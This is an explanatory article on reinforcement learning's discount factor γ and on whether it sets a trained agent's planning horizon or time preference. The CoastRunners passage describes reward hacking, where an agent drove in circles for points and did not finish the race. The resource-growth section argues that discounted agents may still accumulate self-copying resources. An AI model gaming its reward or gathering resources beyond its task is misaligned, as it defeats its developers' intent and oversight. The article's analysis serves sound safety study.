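# Whether the training discount factor sets a learned agent's planning horizon

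## What are a discount factor, a planning horizon and a time preference?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, observes what happens next and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Developers have used the method to train game-playing programs and walking robots, and more recently to fine-tune language models. The standard formulation includes a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies a reward by γ once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 if it arrives one step later and about 0.98 if it arrives two steps later.

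A developer may train an agent with a γ of 0.99 because learning goes better that way. It does not follow that the trained agent cares less about later outcomes or looks only about 100 steps ahead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that a smaller γ makes the agent focus more on immediate rewards, which can easily be read as describing the finished agent.

The answer matters for AI safety because some people hope that an agent trained with heavy discounting would have little use for accumulating resources, such as money or computing power, over the long term, since the benefits would come too late to count. That hope fails if the discount is only part of the training algorithm and the agent doesn't learn to discount future rewards itself.

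### The parts of the problem

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which describes the current situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving car and the health of a patient as examples. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an action.

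Many tasks come in episodes. An episode is one run of a task, such as a game of chess, after which the environment resets and no later reward counts. Other tasks, like balancing a power grid, have no natural end.

Training needs a measure of long-run success to compare policies. This measure is the value function, which gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected total if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy, so an agent with a good Q-function can act well by picking the action with the highest value. Many systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward to evaluate those actions.

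Model-based methods estimate how the environment responds to actions, then compute a policy as if that estimate were accurate. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly from experience. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines planning as reasoning about what to do in the future. A model-based agent may do this explicitly, by simulating possible futures before each move. A model-free network has no such procedure built in, but its choices may still depend on consequences far in the future.

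### From γ to the effective horizon

Write r₀ for the reward at the current step, r₁ for the next one, and so on. The discounted return is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

or, in short, the sum of γᵏrₖ over all future steps k. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible.

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, forever. The return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, S is 100, so the endless stream of rewards is worth as much as 100 undiscounted ones. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. It is also the highest value any state can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They relate it to a half-life, because the number of steps a reward takes to lose half its weight grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

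| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |

The recurring 37% is roughly 1/e, the weight that remains at the effective horizon whenever γ is close to 1. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and at γ = 0.99 more than a third of the total weight lies beyond step 100. A reward 1,000 steps away can also matter, but it would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally.

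When γ = 0, the sum includes only the immediate reward, so training is myopic. When γ = 1, future rewards are not discounted, which works for episodes that end but can make the sum infinite for tasks that never end.

### Steps and clock time

The exponent in γᵏ counts decisions. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) states that discrete-time decision-making has "no notion of physical time". The same γ can therefore discount rewards at very different rates per second, depending on how often the agent makes decisions.

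*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) trained a four-legged robot that acts 20 times a second, so 100 steps last five seconds. For an agent whose actions take ten minutes each, 100 steps last nearly 17 hours. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used hospital records to train a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. It acts every four hours, so 100 steps would take almost 17 days, but each patient's record covers only 80 hours, or 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of the record would keep more than 80% of its weight, so the end of the episode would limit which rewards count in training far more than the discount would.

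Some developers choose a horizon in clock time and work back to γ. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the horizon as H = T/(1−γ), where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 therefore gives a horizon of roughly three minutes of play. The developers later resumed training from the same agent with horizons of up to 12 minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to a horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes by the same formula.

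If the length of a step changes, γ must also change to keep the discounting per second the same. The new γ is the old γ raised to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Doubling the step length, for example, changes γ from 0.99 to 0.9801. The effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50, which cover about the same amount of time because each step is twice as long.

### Two readings of γ

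One can read γ as a statement of what the designer wants, an interpretation that comes from economics. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trace exponential discounting to Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounted utility model, in which a benefit loses a fixed fraction of its worth with each period of delay. The discount expresses what economists call time preference, which is how much less someone values the same outcome because it comes later. Machine learning texts still use this vocabulary. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), γ "represents the value of time", and in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) it determines the "present value" of future rewards.

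Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time discounting and time preference*, distinguish time preference from the many other considerations that affect choices over time. For example, someone who takes money today because the payer may disappear tomorrow is not necessarily impatient.

γ can also describe that kind of risk in the task the designer has in mind. Suppose the task has a constant chance of 1−γ of ending at every step, with no reward afterwards. The agent collects a reward k steps away only if the task continues for k steps, which happens with probability γᵏ. The expected total of undiscounted rewards then equals the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, the chance of ending is 1% per step and the task lasts 100 steps on average, which is also the effective horizon.

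An early related idea comes from game theory. According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games with the condition that play ends with probability 1. Fedus and colleagues take the explicit link between risk and discounting from a 1998 paper by Sozou, who also showed that uncertainty about the size of the risk produces other discount curves, including the hyperbolic curve that fits much human and animal behavior. Unlike an impatient agent, an agent that discounts only because the task might end has no reason to keep discounting once that risk is gone.

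The other reading treats γ as a setting that makes learning work, regardless of anyone's preferences. This reading comes from dynamic programming, the technique that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for computing good policies. It repeatedly replaces the estimated value of a state with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass shrinks the largest error in these estimates to at most γ times its former size. The estimates therefore converge when γ is below 1, and the guaranteed convergence is faster when γ is lower. This guarantee no longer strictly holds for neural-network agents, but their developers still lower γ to keep training stable. Fedus and colleagues note that recent work treats γ as a hyperparameter, a setting that developers tune for results.

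Practice often fits better with treating γ as a tuning parameter than as a preference about time. *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023) varied how often an agent acts and rescaled γ to keep discounting per unit of time constant. If γ expressed a preference about time, it would have needed no further tuning after this rescaling. But the rescaling made performance more sensitive to step length, and tuning γ separately for each length could improve it. Holding the clock-time horizon fixed worked better for a controller of rotating detonation engines in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), but the paper's reason for doing so in one of its setups was also performance, since training went better than with a fixed γ.

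OpenAI Five is a starker example. An average game of Dota 2 lasts about 40 minutes, so with a three-minute horizon, a reward for winning at the end has a weight of a few millionths when the game begins. The developers plainly wanted their system to win, and intermediate rewards, for things like kills, let it learn before the game ended. γ was therefore a poor guide to the developers' own priorities.

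### Three quantities under similar names

The effective horizon is a property of the training objective. The planning horizon describes the trained policy, and is how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect which action the policy chooses. Time preference is how much less the agent values the same outcome when it comes later.

The literature does not consistently distinguish these terms. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call 1/(1−γ) the agent's "planning horizon" and mention other researchers who use "effective horizon" for a number of look-ahead steps. Calling 1/(1−γ) the planning horizon is harmless in a proof about optimal policies, where γ is part of the problem's definition. For a network produced by imperfect training, however, it assumes that the training discount factor sets the agent's planning horizon, which is the claim in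 question.

A hypothetical agent runs a greenhouse, acting every ten minutes. Its developers trained it with γ = 0.99, so the effective horizon of its training is 100 steps, or nearly 17 hours. An engineer tests the finished policy by altering the weather forecast in its input. Changes to the next three hours of the forecast affect how the agent controls the vents and heaters, but changes beyond that have no effect, so its planning horizon is 18 steps.

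The engineer then has the agent choose between saving 0.9 kilograms of tomatoes immediately and saving one kilogram three hours, or 18 steps, later. Training gave a reward 18 steps away about 83% of its full weight, so an agent that had adopted this weighting would choose the 0.9 kilograms. The greenhouse agent waits for the full kilogram, even when the immediate offer rises to 0.99 kilograms. Its choices suggest that it has almost no time preference.

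One ordinary training run could produce all of this. Long-range forecasts may have been too noisy to learn from, and choices between an early and a late harvest may have been too rare for the discount factor to affect what the network learned. The opposite result would have been harder to interpret. An agent that took the smaller early harvest might be impatient, or it might have learned that greenhouses sometimes lose power. Frederick and colleagues warn about confusing these two kinds of explanation in people.

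### Where γ is when the network runs

In most systems the discount factor γ appears only in the training code. For example, the policy of Smith and colleagues' walking robot receives only the tilt of the body, its linear and angular velocity, the angles and velocities of the joints, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. It outputs target positions for 12 joints. Training moves the critic's estimate toward the reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, and this is the only place γ is used. Training then adjusts the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly.

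Agents without a separate actor are tied a little more directly to γ. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a deep Q-network that estimates discounted returns, so a discount is part of what its outputs mean. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Still, the network's only input is the state, and its estimates reflect γ only as accurately as it has learned them.

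Some agents do use γ after training. Fedus and colleagues cite two designs, Horde and γ-nets, in which γ is an argument that one can vary to query different timescales. A model-based agent that simulates futures before each move may also apply γ to the rewards it predicts. But with an ordinary policy network, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.5 in the configuration file after training would not change how the robot walks. γ can affect that network's behavior only through what the network learned during training.

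## When does discounting make the best policy short-sighted?

Suppose training finds the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected discounted return from every state. With no learning errors, γ affects the policy as much as it ever can. Even then, a low γ makes the optimal policy short-sighted in some tasks and leaves it unchanged in others.

In the simplest case, an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after k steps, but not both. Waiting is worth 10γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, waiting 100 steps is worth 3.7, so the agent waits. Waiting 300 steps is worth only 0.49, so the agent takes the 1. The two options are worth the same at a delay of about 229 steps.

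An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward R later should wait for the larger one if the delay is less than ln R / (−ln γ) steps. When γ is close to 1, this is roughly ln R times the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the agent would wait up to 229 steps for a reward of 10, 687 steps for a reward of 1,000, and 1,374 steps for a reward of a million.

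The two rewards also have to conflict. If the agent can pick up the 1 without delaying the 10, it does so at every γ.

### Distant goals under heavy discounting

In a deterministic maze with one exit, where the only reward is 1 for getting out, a route of n steps is worth γⁿ⁻¹. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, this value shrinks as n grows, so the shortest route is optimal whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999. If the exit is 1,000 steps away and a wrong turn at the first junction leads to a dead end 800 steps later, the optimal policy avoids that turn even when the effective horizon is two steps. Only γ = 0 and γ = 1 give different results, because every route longer than one step is worth 0 at γ = 0, and every route that gets out is worth 1 at γ = 1.

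This result holds only when outcomes are certain. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) cites Koenig and Liu, who showed that a discounted agent may choose a short, risky path over a longer, safe one. Suppose a 10-step path has a 50% chance of ending in a pit, while a 20-step path always reaches the goal. The agent prefers the safe path only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5, which means γ must be above about 0.93.

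Discounting can make the best policy short-sighted when there is more than one source of reward. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the far wall, but a step in a puddle in the middle gives −0.5. When γ is above about 0.7, the optimal policy goes to the wall, for a total undiscounted reward of −6.5. Below that, it stays in the puddle, for a total of −11.

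Heavy discounting also need not make an agent short-sighted when the reward grows over time. Suppose a resource starts at size 1 and grows by a fraction g per step, and the agent can harvest it once for a reward equal to its size. Harvesting after k steps then has a discounted value of (γ(1+g))ᵏ. If γ(1+g) is greater than 1, this value rises with every step of waiting. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 2% per step, the discounted value of a harvest after 1,000 steps is about 17,000 times that of an immediate one.

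*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) expresses discounting as an interest rate, ρ = (1−γ)/γ. The agent should wait as long as the stock's growth rate, g, exceeds ρ, which is the ordinary rule for leaving money in an investment. The break-even growth rate per step is about 1% at γ = 0.99, about 11% at γ = 0.9, and 100% at γ = 0.5. If growth stayed above the break-even rate forever, there would be no best time to harvest, and an agent that always waited would never receive anything. If growth gradually slows, the best policy is to harvest when it falls to that rate.

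The hope that a heavily discounted agent would have little use for accumulating resources therefore depends on how fast those resources grow. At γ = 0.99, a resource is worth accumulating if it doubles in less than 69 steps, the half-life of the discount. For an agent that acts every ten minutes, that is about 11.5 hours. Such an agent would immediately spend money that earns 5% a year, because it grows by about a millionth per step, but would leave something that could copy itself several times a day to grow.

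### Rewards that cancel the discount

Developers can also change the reward so that a discounted agent does what an undiscounted one would do. Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable reward exists for every γ above 0 when episodes have a known maximum length. The simplest version divides the reward at step t by γᵗ. Discounting multiplies it by γᵗ, so the two factors cancel and the discounted return equals the sum of the original rewards. The new reward depends on the time step as well as the state, so in general the agent's input needs to include how much of the episode is left.

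A second construction adds a bonus to each reward, equal to 1−γ times the total that the best undiscounted policy can expect from the next step onward. This is exactly the amount that discounting removes. In the puddle grid, the modified reward contained so much information about the future that even a fully myopic agent could use it to take the best route to the wall.

Calculating the bonus requires the value of the best policy, which a developer normally doesn't know. Tessler and Mannor therefore trained a second model to produce the new reward. They compared stretches of the agent's experience and adjusted the model until those with a higher original total also had a higher discounted total under the new reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, this raised the average score at γ = 0.99 from about 3,200 to about 3,400. The new reward also helped at lower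 discount factors, but results varied more between runs as γ fell.

When γ = 0, rewards cannot express every ranking of histories. Suppose an agent starting at A can go to B and then C for a total reward of 2, to B and then D for a total of −1, or to E for a total of 1. Myopic training scores only the first move, so both histories through B get the same score, and no choice of rewards can rank the history through E between them. Individual actions can still be far-sighted if the immediate reward already reflects a judgment about later consequences, as a supervisor's approval might.

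### Why exact optimization matters

Exact optimization can find the shortest way out of the maze at any γ between 0 and 1, but a trained network cannot do so at every γ. At γ = 0.9, an exit 1,000 steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁶. A route two steps longer is worth 19% less, which exact arithmetic can detect. But the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a network using that format would round both values to zero. Its ordinary estimation errors would hide the difference at much shorter distances. Dividing the reward by γᵗ to offset the discount creates another problem, because the reward at step 1,000 would have to be almost 6 × 10⁴⁵ times its original size.

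The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. A higher γ doesn't always make it large. At γ = 0.999 the exit is worth 0.37, but a two-step detour lowers that value by only 0.0007. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that raising γ toward 1 works particularly well when action gaps are large, and that methods using neural networks or other approximations may fail when the gaps collapse over long horizons. Because real training introduces errors, a low γ can thus make a trained agent short-sighted even in a task where it would not affect the optimal policy.

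### A choice that reverses twice

Raising γ does not always move the optimal policy steadily from early rewards to later ones. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) give a simple counterexample in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. At a fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². This exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so as γ rises, the optimal choice switches from left to right and then back to left.

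| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

The agent's choice switches at γ ≈ 0.28 and γ ≈ 0.72, where 50γ − 50γ² equals 10. Below 0.28, the agent goes left because the 50 is too far away to matter much. Between the two points, it goes right and accepts the later loss, because the 50 counts for much more than the loss. Above 0.72, the loss cancels most of the gain, so the agent goes left, as the most short-sighted agent does.

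In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show that there can be any even number of reversals, at any chosen discount factors. Their example also has two options. The first pays 1 immediately, and the second pays rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. One can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at each of the chosen discount factors, and the better option changes at each crossing.

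As γ rises, the best choice can switch more than once only if some later consequences favor one branch and others favor the other. In a second fork from Samiei and colleagues, the right branch leads to a single delayed reward, worth 200γ⁴ at the fork, and the alternative is an immediate reward of 10. The best choice switches only once, from the immediate reward to the delayed one, at a γ of about 0.47.

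### Blackwell optimality

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also earns the highest possible average reward per step in the long run. The best choice therefore stops changing before γ reaches 1, however often it changes at lower values. In the first fork, going left is Blackwell optimal and the threshold is about 0.72.

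Grand-Clément and Petrik present the proof in two steps. For a fixed policy, each state's value depends linearly on the values of the next states, and solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ.

In the second step, we need to compare only finitely many policies, since it is enough to consider those that always take the same action in the same state. The comparisons therefore produce finitely many crossing points, so there is a highest one. Above it, no two policies change order, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal up to 1.

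Grand-Clément and Petrik also correct a common mistake about the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In one of their examples, this threshold is 3/4, even though an option that pays 1 immediately is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upward. A second option's value rises to exactly 1 at γ = 3/4 and then falls. An algorithm run at 3/4 could therefore return either option, and the second is worse at every higher γ.

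A developer who cares about long-run results may need a discount factor γ extremely close to 1. Denis studies an environment in which an agent can stay put and collect a small reward r at every step, or travel D steps to a place where it collects a larger reward R at every step. Traveling is better when γ is above (r/R) raised to the power 1/D. If R is ten times r, this threshold is about 0.977 for a journey of 100 steps, 0.998 for 1,000 steps and 0.9998 for 10,000 steps. For any γ below 1, a long enough journey raises the threshold above it. Denis also shows that knowing any two of r, R and D is not enough to choose a safe γ, because the threshold can still be higher, depending on the third.

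A small risk of permanent harm can raise the threshold, as distance can. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of problems with such a risk. In a version with ten states, the agent can either do nothing in the first state or collect a reward of 1. Each time it collects, it has a 10% chance of entering a chain of eight states. From each of these, it has a 90% chance of returning to the first state and a 10% chance of moving one state further along. After the eighth is a trap, where the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step forever.

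Each decision to collect has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading directly to the trap. Falling in loses the reward from roughly one effective horizon of steps, so collecting is the better choice until the effective horizon reaches about a billion steps. Even at γ = 0.99999999, the optimal policy still collects, so it eventually falls into the trap and has the worst possible long-run average reward.

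General formulas for a safe γ exist. For problems with the same number of states, size of rewards and precision of probabilities, Allamigeon and colleagues' formula guarantees Blackwell optimality if γ is within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik's earlier formula requires γ to be within about 10⁻⁵⁵³ of 1. These results help with the theory of computing long-run optimal policies, but they are little use for setting γ in ordinary training, because they require a finite problem with known parameters and the computation standard methods need grows with 1/(1−γ).

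A discount factor γ just above the threshold isn't enough in practice either, because the two best policies have almost the same value there. Denis tested this with a learning algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal value, in a small environment with a threshold of about 0.847. When γ was above the threshold by less than 10⁻¹⁰, all five runs learned to stay with the small reward, after an average of 26 billion samples. The measured gap in value was about 0.0005, far smaller than the algorithm's allowed error of 0.05. With γ = 0.85, all five runs learned to travel to the larger reward.

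In a well-known case of reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the designer did not want), an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles to collect points and did not finish the race. OpenAI blamed a faulty reward function, but Denis argues that too low a γ could have led the agent to favor the points over the finish. This explanation works only if finishing earned enough reward to outweigh the points. Otherwise, raising γ would have favored driving in circles even more.

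### Tasks that never end

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that there may be no optimal policy for a given γ in large continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data center. Under discounting, a policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. When an agent can store a separate action for each state, some policy always meets this standard. A neural network of limited size can represent only some policies, and the optimal one may not be among them. Of the policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from others, so none is best from every state.

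Choosing between policies requires a rule for how much each state counts. One option is to count only the states where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never see those states again. Another option is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it, but then the discount factor γ no longer affects which policy is best.

Let r̄ be the policy's average reward per step. If one picks a state at random according to how often the policy visits it, the expected reward is r̄ at that step and at every later step. The expected discounted return is then r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ). For any fixed γ, this is the average reward times a constant, so every γ ranks the policies in the same order. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make the same point in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). Naik and colleagues, who include Sutton, cite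 the book for the conclusion that γ becomes a setting of the algorithm and is no longer part of the objective.

γ can affect behavior in continuing tasks. Naik and colleagues describe a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. Common algorithms estimate each action's discounted value from the current state and pick the highest, so they choose the 1 when γ is low and the 2 when it is high enough. But γ doesn't change which policy has the highest discounted value averaged over the states it visits. That average also includes the states just before the delayed reward, where the reward is barely discounted. Each reward counts once from every earlier state, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which have the same sum for every reward.

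Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing average reward directly, which removes γ from the objective. Their argument does not apply to tasks with real episodes, where the total reward per episode already ranks all policies. But they add that many tasks have episodes so long that the tasks are "episodic in name only". In those tasks, the effect of γ depends on both the learning algorithm and the stated objective.

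### Inferring γ from behavior

An observer can't always work out an agent's exact discount factor from its behavior, because different values of γ can lead to the same optimal policy. In a finite problem, γ can take infinitely many values, but only finitely many policies assign one action to each state. Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with a single policy that is optimal throughout. Apart from ties, the policies on either side of a boundary assign different actions in only one state.

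*What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) uses this result to find every γ that could explain an observed policy. The method compares the policy with each alternative that differs in a single state and solves for the discount factors at which the two are equally good. It then checks the intervals between these values to find where the observed policy is optimal. In an example with four states and two actions, the optimal policy changes only at discount factors of about 0.38 and 0.91, so someone who observes the middle policy can conclude only that γ is between those values.

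The range of possible discount factors becomes much wider if the agent might be slightly imperfect. In the same example, the policy that is optimal for γ above 0.91 achieves at least 90% of the best possible value for every γ from 0.09 upward. An observer who allows for a 10% shortfall can therefore rule out only values below 0.09. An observer learns even less from the maze, because its shortest route fits every γ between 0 and 1. At the fork, going left fits two separate ranges, one short-sighted and one far-sighted.

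Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of discount factors that could explain its behavior. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with a γ of 0.9 in 20 successive environments with different rewards and transition probabilities, and kept only the discount factors that fit every policy. The range narrowed to 0.90 with 10 states and three actions, and to between 0.87 and 0.91 with 50 states and seven actions.

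Estimation was easier in these simulations because the observer knew the rewards and the whole policy, and the agent was a perfect optimizer with a fixed γ. These conditions may all fail for a trained network, and a mistake about the reward alone can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose developers train an agent perfectly at γ = 0.9 after dividing the reward at each time step t by 0.9ᵗ. An observer who knew only the original rewards would think the agent did not discount at all.

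## Why is the discount factor set low, and what does training then optimize?

Developers usually judge a finished agent by its total undiscounted reward per episode. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, note that few real-world tasks call for maximizing discounted reward. Developers still train with γ below 1 because the resulting agents often earn more undiscounted reward than agents trained with γ = 1. Most popular algorithms leave out part of the discounting that the theory requires, so in general they don't exactly optimize either the discounted return or the total reward.

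### Noise in the return

An agent judges an action by the rewards that follow it, but most of those rewards depend on other actions and on chance. Suppose every reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1. The undiscounted return over 1,000 steps then has a variance of 1,000. Discounting multiplies the noise k steps away by γᵏ, and its variance by γ²ᵏ, so the total variance falls to about 1/(1−γ²), which is 50 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the agent would need about 20 times as many episodes to average the noise down to the same level.

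Discounting also shrinks the effects that the agent is trying to detect. At γ = 0.99, the typical size of the noise falls to 22% of its undiscounted level. An action's effect on a single later reward keeps more than 22% of its size, and so becomes easier to detect, only if that reward arrives within about 149 steps. An effect 300 steps away keeps only 5% of its size and becomes harder to detect. A lower γ therefore makes short-range consequences easier to learn and long-range ones harder.

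When an algorithm uses the critic's estimate for the next state in place of the later rewards, any error in that estimate is multiplied by γ and carried into the new estimate. If each step adds an error of ε, the errors can build up to ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a precise theory of a similar problem in model-based agents. It distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γₑ, is part of the goal. The guidance discount factor, γ, is a setting of the planning algorithm that the developer can choose freely. The agent computes the optimal policy for γ in a model estimated from data, then follows it in the real environment, where its value is measured using γₑ. The planning loss is the most value this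 policy loses, from any starting state, compared with the best policy.

With a perfect model, the only reason to choose γ below γₑ would be to save computing time. With an estimated model, Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R · (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2SAN/δ) / (2n) )

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has observed the outcome of each action in each state. N is the number of policies that are optimal at γ, given the rewards, for at least one set of transition probabilities.

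The first term of the bound is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. It equals R times the difference between the effective horizons, 1/(1−γₑ) and 1/(1−γ), so it is zero when γ = γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ. A wrong transition probability causes a larger loss when the values of the possible next states differ more, and they can differ by up to R/(1−γ). This loss accumulates over the effective horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ).

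The number of policies that could be optimal in some environment, N, also grows with γ. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal (assuming no ties). With A actions and s states, there are Aˢ possible policies, and when γ is close enough to 1, at least Aˢ⁻² of them could be optimal in some environment. Any policy that could be optimal at one γ could also be optimal at a higher γ. For example, if a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5, it is also optimal at γ = 0.9 in a slower version of the same environment where each move takes nine steps on average, because every policy is then worth exactly five times what it was worth before.

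A planner with a high γ therefore has more policies to choose from, and with little data, some will look good by luck, a problem known as overfitting. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, raising γ steadily improved the chosen policy's score in the estimated model, but its score in the real environment improved at first and then got worse.

If N is fixed, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon proportional to √n, so quadrupling the data doubles that horizon. But the bound is very conservative. With 10 states, two actions, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted, the horizon that minimizes it reaches 10 steps only after about 11,000 observations of each action in each state.

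In experiments on problems of this size, much less data was enough for looking ahead to help. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with γₑ = 0.99 and, for each one, drew 1,000 datasets of each size, containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of 10 random actions. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. Even the largest datasets had only about 25 observations per state-action pair. The developer didn't need to know the best γ in advance, because testing each candidate on held-out data gave a loss close to that of the best fixed γ at every dataset size.

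The pattern also holds for search depth. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures before each move, on a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, but UCT earned the most reward when it searched to an intermediate depth of at most 20 steps. The best depth increased as simulations per move rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

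Later work supports this account. Jiang and colleagues had not established whether N rises gradually with γ or jumps, and a jump would make γ a poor control. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that N seems to rise gradually. In *POMRL* (2022), the best γ increased with more samples and when the planner gave more weight to correct prior knowledge about the environment. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning depth of an agent with a learned neural-network model, without changing the network. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the score on three of them was 9% to 86% lower than at the default depth.

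In all these systems, a low guidance discount or a shallow search makes the agent short-sighted, because the agent uses that setting to compute its actions. But the developers choose the setting so that the agent performs well by a longer-term standard, and they would raise it if they had a better model.

### A discount that acts as a penalty

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that a lower γ can also reduce overfitting in agents without a model. Regularization methods stop a learning system from fitting noise, often by penalizing large numbers in the system. Amit and colleagues prove that lowering γ in a standard critic is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

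When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, training adjusts the critic's estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). For any higher discount factor γₑ, this expression is equal to

(γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The brackets contain the ordinary adjustment at γₑ, with slightly larger rewards, and a last term that pulls V(s) toward zero, exactly as a penalty proportional to V(s)² would. The factor in front only changes the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). For γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the rewards are 10% larger, the learning rate is 9% lower and the penalty is 0.05·V(s)². If both versions start with the same network and train on the same data in the same order, they have identical weights after every update.

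A log of the network's weights therefore could not show whether the developers had used γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.99 with a penalty. Even with unlimited data, both versions train the critic toward values discounted at 0.9, so using γ = 0.99 with the penalty doesn't make the critic more far-sighted.

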